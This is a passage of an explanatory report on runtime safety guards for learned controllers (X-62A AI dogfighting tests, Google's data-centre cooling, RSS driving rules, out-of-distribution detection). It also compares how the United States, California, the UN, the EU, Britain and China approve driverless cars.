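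In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, Kohler reported for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI agent during the dogfights. The Defense Department did not say who won, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

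This is good evidence that a test team can fly unproven software without losing an aircraft, but weaker evidence that the agents themselves were safe. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop gives the number of automatic safety trips, which would show how often the agents approached a limit. A safety pilot also could not have helped much at the closest point, because the aircraft were little more than a second apart if 1,200 mph was their closing speed.

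The safety trips may not have covered every danger either. A limit on g-force or altitude concerns only the X-62A, but a separation rule also depends on the other aircraft. The Defense Department said the team trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and obey combat training rules, "in advance of formal verification methods". The protection therefore came partly from behaviour the agents had learned and partly from a cooperative opponent who followed the same rules.

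Real flights also revealed faults that the simulator had not. Pilots found that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers built this into its training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The guard gave them time to find this fault in flight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft without one.

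### Later tests of the guard and the agents

A guard that disconnects the controller altogether can be abrupt. In September 2024 the X-62A tested a smoother one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, such as a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is h. The guard then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

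command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the guard intervenes. If h is in seconds and β is 0.7, the backup supplies 3 per cent of the command with five seconds to spare, half with one second, and all of it with none.

The team told the human pilots who flew these tests to try to break the limits. In one test, a pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the guard kept the aircraft between those altitudes. In another, the guard was meant to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load went beyond the limit by fractions of a g, although the simplified model behind the guard predicted no overshoot. The overshoot did no harm, but it shows that a proof about a guard applies to the model of the aircraft and not directly to the aircraft. Engineers can allow for this by setting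 the guard's limit slightly inside the real one.

In 2025 a project called Have Remy trained agents to dodge simulated missiles and tried at least five of them on the X-62A. Most behaved as expected, but a flight test engineer told Aerospace America that one agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. The crew could take over if the agent exceeded its safety limits, so they did not need to predict such behaviour, though the guard did not help explain it.

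Tests on the X-62A had not yet included real sensors or uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot. The programme has since added a real infrared sensor, and in spring 2026 an agent used its live data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In parallel tests, the school tried stronger rules for keeping agents within limits set by users (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Relying on a sensor also makes the guard's task harder, because a limit on the distance to another aircraft is useful only if the guard has that aircraft's position.

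DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a modified standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who could take control by flipping a switch. The Air Force is also developing combat aircraft with nobody aboard. In October a pilot in an F-22 gave broad orders to one of these, the YFQ-44A, and its software determined how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The X-62A's safety trips hand the aircraft to a pilot in the cockpit, but a guard on an uncrewed aircraft has to fall back on something the software can do by itself, such as circling at a safe height.

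### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres use a lot of electricity to keep their servers cool. From 2016 Google used a learned system that recommended to staff how to set the fans, pumps and other equipment. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators found it laborious to apply its recommendations by hand, and asked whether the system could apply them directly.

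Google announced in August 2018 that it had made this change at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how the system works. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits and sends it to the data centre.

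Several safeguards apply before and after that choice:

- The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen actions against limits that the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system then checks them against a separate list.
- Monitoring continues after the change. If the system breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
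- Operators can overrule the system or switch it off at any time, and ordinary rule-based automation then takes over smoothly.

The second check, inside the building, is the most valuable of these. It does not rely on the neural networks, so it can reject a dangerous instruction even when their confidence is high. It can also catch an instruction corrupted on its way from the cloud.

Google reported that energy efficiency improved by 12 per cent when direct control began and by around 30 per cent nine months later, which it attributed to more data. The company compared these results with its own past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for some of the gain. The advisory system's 40 per cent may not be directly comparable, but Google had restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings. Gamble and Gao say that this gave up some savings in return for safety,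 and that Google would widen the range as the technology matured.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, reports that live trials of a learned controller at two commercial buildings cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. In the same year, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a learned controller had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand because conventional automation could not control the process. These results come from the companies themselves, but they suggest that direct control can work beyond Google's own buildings.

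### A guard has to detect the danger

Temperature is easy to guard because a thermometer measures the danger directly and engineers already know a safe way to run the equipment. Suppose a server hall is at 24°C, must not exceed 27°C, and warms by 0.2°C a minute when the cooling is too weak. If the backup cooling takes five minutes to work, the guard can wait ten minutes, until the hall reaches 26°C, before starting the backup. Altitude is similar, although events happen faster.

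A guard still needs accurate readings. Boeing's MCAS was a simple protective function, and a false reading from one sensor made it push an aircraft that was flying normally towards the ground. A guard with several thermometers can compare them and ignore one that disagrees. But no instrument directly measures whether a child is about to run into the road, so a guard for a car on a city street has to use perception software, which is often the learned component that engineers wanted to guard against.

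One response is to have the system detect when its inputs are unlike its training data, and then slow down or hand over control. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for doing this. They distinguish several ways a system that reads traffic signs in Europe could go wrong. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The system may also have failed to learn a sign from adequate data because of how engineers set up the training.

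Of these cases, a check on operating conditions would catch only the Chinese sign. The car could be on the right road, in the right weather and below the speed limit, and still meet something its network had never learned. Conditions can also drift. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a network trained on daytime pictures and then used at night, and of a camera that starts to produce blurred images.

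A natural method is to train a second network to estimate how probable each picture is, given the training pictures, and to treat improbable pictures as unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained such networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers. The networks gave higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers tend to be smoother and less varied, and the estimates depended heavily on such details rather than on what the pictures showed. A guard that used this method would have passed the unfamiliar pictures as especially normal.

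Later methods do better on such tests, but each one still needs a threshold. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary scenes and a car checks once a second, the car would have 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar scenes. A false alarm in a data centre wastes a little electricity, while one on a road may cause the car to brake in front of a lorry.

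### Mobileye's rules for the road

The best-known attempt to write a guard for roads is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. They were researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology. RSS turns five ordinary driving rules into formulas. A car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, take care where it cannot see far, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

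The rule for following another car uses the same calculation as the earlier braking example. If v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front, the minimum distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here ρ is the response time, a is how hard the following car might accelerate during it, b is how hard that car will then brake, and B is how hard the car in front might brake. If the result is negative, no gap is needed. The learned planner may drive in any way while it keeps this distance, and must brake when the gap becomes too small. The researchers argued that there would be no collisions if all road users obeyed the rules and the assumptions held.

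Koopman and two colleagues argued in 2019 that such formulas also have to allow for slopes, bends and changes in grip. The following car in the earlier example needed a gap of 27 metres, but it would need 49 metres if wet leaves reduced its braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. A guard always set for the worst grip would keep cars farther apart than necessary on dry roads, while one set for dry roads would allow too short a gap on wet leaves.

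The rule about limited visibility is harder still. On a street lined with parked cars, a child might step out five metres ahead. A car that starts braking after 0.4 seconds, at 6 metres per second squared, could stop in time only if it was travelling at less than about 13 mph. Few people drive that slowly past every parked car. RSS therefore requires the car to allow only for what is reasonably foreseeable, and somebody has to decide what that includes. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions developers need to make about other road users but does not set the values.

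Even with agreement on every value, perception would remain a problem, because the formulas work on a list of objects with positions and speeds. A guard using the list from Uber's software in Tempe would have treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary or moving along the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is part of research that extends the guard to perception, partly by using different sensors or algorithms that are less likely to fail together. For example, a simple lidar check might brake for any solid object in the lane without trying to classify it. It could have detected Herzberg once she entered the car's lane, but it might also brake for a drifting plastic bag. Uber had delayed its car's braking because of false alarms like that.

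## Who gives permission: approval rules in the United States, Europe and China

Governments decide whether a car may use public roads and what evidence they require first. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government mostly steps in when something goes wrong. A United Nations regulation approved in June 2026 requires a public authority to examine the evidence beforehand. China grants permission in stages.

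### American self-certification

Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicle design and equipment, states license drivers, and states and cities regulate what happens on the road, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Washington, D.C.'s transport department. In a driverless car the equipment does the driving, which can leave a gap between federal and state rules. Federal standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, but no federal test checks whether software can drive, and state driving tests are for people.

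In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and may then put it on the road without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA opened its audit of Tesla's Cybercab on the same day the taxi began commercial service.

After release, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. In June 2025 it relaxed its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the agency can't calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

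The maker of a car without pedals can apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, or wait for NHTSA to finish rewriting the standards, but neither route includes a driving test.

NHTSA also began to update its guidance on automated driving in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects UN papers on vehicle rules. The possible chapters include safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, which cover most of what went wrong at Cruise and Waymo. But the agency plans to take comments until 31 July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

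### The bills in Congress

The main proposal to change this system is the SELF DRIVE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a February version of the bill, would bar companies from selling an automated driving system before preparing a safety case. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. The company would have to explain how its cars recognise the limits of their operating conditions, obey traffic laws, and respond to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

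However, the company would have to give NHTSA its safety case only on request, so its cars could be on the road before any official had read it. The bill also makes some important parts of the case optional, including how the company checks software updates and monitors cars in service. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an August 2025 software release, which is a good reason to make both parts compulsory.

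The bill would settle the Cybercab dispute for future cars. Federal standards could no longer require controls that only a human driver would use, as long as passengers could order the car to stop safely and then get out. The bill would also create a national crash database and make companies report their automated mileage every quarter. If NHTSA published the crash and mileage data, researchers could calculate crash rates for every company, whereas the IIHS was able to do so only for Waymo.

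The bill would override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Much of the disagreement about the bill is over this. Smart Cities Dive reported that it advanced 12 to 11 in February, with Debbie Dingell, one of its sponsors, withdrawing her support and voting against it. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, describes this as a subcommittee vote and still listed the bill at that stage in June.

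A broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, passed the full committee by 48 votes to 1. According to Consumer Reports (2026), it addresses misleading claims about automation, among other things, and its supporters expect Congress to include it in a large transport funding bill. Driverless trucks come under a different committee and agency (Holland & Knight, 2026).

*Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that the funding bill had not reached the House floor by mid-July. On 19 November, *Thursday's Headlines Take On the Status Quo* (Aued, 2026) was still reporting on who supported it, so Congress had apparently not yet made safety cases compulsory.

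### California's permits

California requires more before it lets a car drive itself. A company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers.

California's DMV adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The Assembly Transportation Committee calls them the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing in April 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

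For cars, the 50,000-mile requirement is easy to meet. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about two hours. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash (e⁻⁰·¹⁹ ≈ 0.83). A system three times as dangerous would still have about a 57 per cent chance. The requirement can expose a very bad system, but to find less obvious problems the DMV depends on the safety case and on having staff who can find its weak points.

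California's rules are stronger once a company has its permit. Since 1 July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, though he sees some validity in the argument that counting violations is enough to motivate it (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The count may be more valuable than the fine, because Texas had no such count of Waymo's school-bus violations until a school district with cameras on its buses made one.

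Companies must also report system failures, stalled cars, hard braking and miles driven, so the DMV can notice trouble before anyone is hurt. In an emergency, local officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, instead of suspending the whole permit, as it did with Cruise. For example, its November 2026 order kept Waymo off freeways.

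### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation on automated driving systems, now numbered 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning how it organises safety work throughout the product's life. Uber's test unit in 2018, which had no safety division and no formal safety plan, would presumably have failed this audit.

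The manufacturer tests its system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It has to show in a safety case that its test methods, including the simulator, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, it must monitor its cars and report how they perform, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the regulation relies more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the approval harder to game, but the result depends heavily on how skilled the assessors are and what they think to ask.

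An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it determines what such a driver would do, and no method is presumed to be better than another. One company might use a simulated attentive driver, as Waymo does, while another might use adjusted crash statistics. Authorities in different countries could therefore accept quite different standards of driving.

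#### When it applies, and to whom

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Members include most European countries, Britain and Japan, and any of them can decline to apply the regulation. The United States, Canada and China never joined. For countries like these, the forum produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*,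 NHTSA asked the public how the draft might relate to future American rules, but the request does not commit the agency to adopting any of it.

The countries that wrote the regulation are already discussing its gaps. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements lack instructions for assessing them. The European Commission has proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan might have helped when Waymo's cars stalled all over San Francisco during a power cut. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

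### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles that work within a set area or along a set route, and for cars that park themselves in particular car parks. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle is free from unreasonable risk and documents why. The national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system. Each country can still regulate how the vehicles operate in its traffic.

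The 2022 regulation postponed rules for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Carmakers had to use the EU's small-series procedure, which allowed up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The Commission planned to have requirements for unlimited production ready by July 2024. It has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from March 2026.

The EU defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. This is an easier standard than the UN's. Suppose average drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have 1.9, and a robotaxi fleet has 2.5. The fleet would meet the EU's standard but not the UN's. Because the EU's definition uses overall risk, a good average can also hide a particular danger, although assessors must look at particular traffic scenarios too.

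The EU rule on remote operation is stricter than American practice. Remote staff may confirm a manoeuvre or ask a stationary car to move at up to 6 km/h, but they may not drive it. The rule would not allow Tesla's remote operators to work as they do now.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard as the UN regulation. Ministers must write safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company is legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. The act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

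### China's staged permits

China began a national pilot for level 3 and level 4 cars in November 2023. A carmaker applies with a fleet operator and a city. After officials assess the model, the cars may run only on approved roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry gave its first two permits for level 3 cars. One allowed speeds of up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and the other up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Cities issue robotaxi permits. Beijing, for example, let companies move the safety driver from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and later out of the car.

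A crash involving driver assistance changed official attitudes. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Roadworks had closed part of the road. Xiaomi said the car had been steering itself at 116 km/h and the driver took over only seconds before the impact.

The following month, the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what driver assistance can do and to stop testing unfinished versions on customers. It also tightened official control over software updates. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. In January 2026, China told a UN meeting about a national regulation for automated driving that is based on the UN's draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*.

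### One robotaxi, two procedures

A company with a two-seat driverless taxi that has no steering wheel could seek permission in California or in a country that applies the UN regulation.

| Evidence | California | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, lights and other equipment | The company certifies the car itself, and NHTSA may check later | The approval authority checks it first |
| The company's safety organisation | The DMV sees whatever the company includes in its safety case | Auditors examine it before approval |
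| Driving tests | The DMV sees mileage and incident reports from both testing phases | The authority examines the results and the methods, including the simulator |
| Safety case | The DMV receives it before deployment | The authority assesses it before approval |
| Behaviour in service | The DMV receives police notices and regular data, and NHTSA receives crash reports | The authority receives the manufacturer's monitoring reports |

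The missing steering wheel would be less of an obstacle under the UN procedure, because the forum amended about 90 existing regulations at the same meeting, partly to accommodate such cars. Unlike a Californian permit, which is valid only in California, the approval would also be valid in other countries that apply the regulation, though each could still decide where the taxi may operate.

Suppose that the taxi has a hidden fault that makes it drive into one in five closed freeway lanes. If its test cars meet a closure every 20,000 miles, they will meet two or three in 50,000 driverless miles, and the chance that the fault never appears is about 61 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁵). If an assessor asked the company to stage ten closures with different layouts, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

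The UN regulation doesn't guarantee that an assessor would ask for this, and the DMV could ask for it too. But a few tests chosen by a sceptical outsider can reveal more than many miles of ordinary driving.

A year later, the company retrains its driving network. In the United States it can install the new version without federal approval. Under UN rules, a manufacturer normally has to tell the authority about changes that affect an approval, and the authority decides whether to test again. That could be slow for a company that releases new software every few weeks. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company develops and changes its AI, so that authorities don't have to approve every updated model. This would save time, but faults can get through a careful release process, as they did with Waymo's August 2025 software.

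### Which kinds of understanding the rules examine

| Rule | Prediction | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards and recalls | Not examined | During an investigation | If NHTSA questions a recall |
| SELF DRIVE Act (proposed) | In a safety case that NHTSA may request | Little beyond a summary of each crash | Optional part of the safety case |
| California's permits | In the safety case, with weak support from test miles | When the DMV asks for it | Before the DMV lifts a restriction |
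| UN regulation | In the safety case and tests, before approval | Through recorded data | In the audit of the company's processes, and through monitoring |

Before a system is released, regulators pay the least attention to whether its behavior can be explained. In October 2026 Japan raised the difficulty of explaining end-to-end systems in the UN working group. It said in its paper that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider special requirements, so any change is probably years away. Britain's inspectors could have the same difficulty, since a legal power to see the network does not ensure that they can understand it.

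### Speed or scrutiny

Supporters of the American approach can argue that developers learn things on the road that no examiner would have thought to test, and that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo's record is strong evidence for this, since its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The US Transportation Department follows this reasoning in its April 2025 framework, which is meant to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", according to Legis1.

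But the public can learn from failures only if people outside the company hear about them. NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The same freedom that let Waymo build its record also allowed Uber's tests in Tempe, where a test car killed a pedestrian.

The evidence for independent scrutiny comes mostly from faults that an outsider could have found by reading the documentation, such as Uber's braking delay and the reliance of Boeing's MCAS on a single sensor. But the FAA certified the 737 MAX, so official approval can also miss such faults. An authority with too few software specialists could delay a system by months and then certify it without finding anything. No authority has yet approved a car under the UN regulation, so it is unknown whether the regulation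 avoids this problem.

The harm a review does also depends on what it delays. If it holds up a new service that is much safer than human drivers, some people will be hurt in crashes that the service would have prevented. If it holds up an update to an existing fleet, the cars keep running the previous version, which the company already knows a good deal about. The case for moving quickly is therefore strongest for letting a small fleet start early and weakest for ordinary updates, which American federal rules leave entirely to the company. When an update urgently repairs a dangerous previous version, a regulator could let the company install it at once and examine it afterwards.
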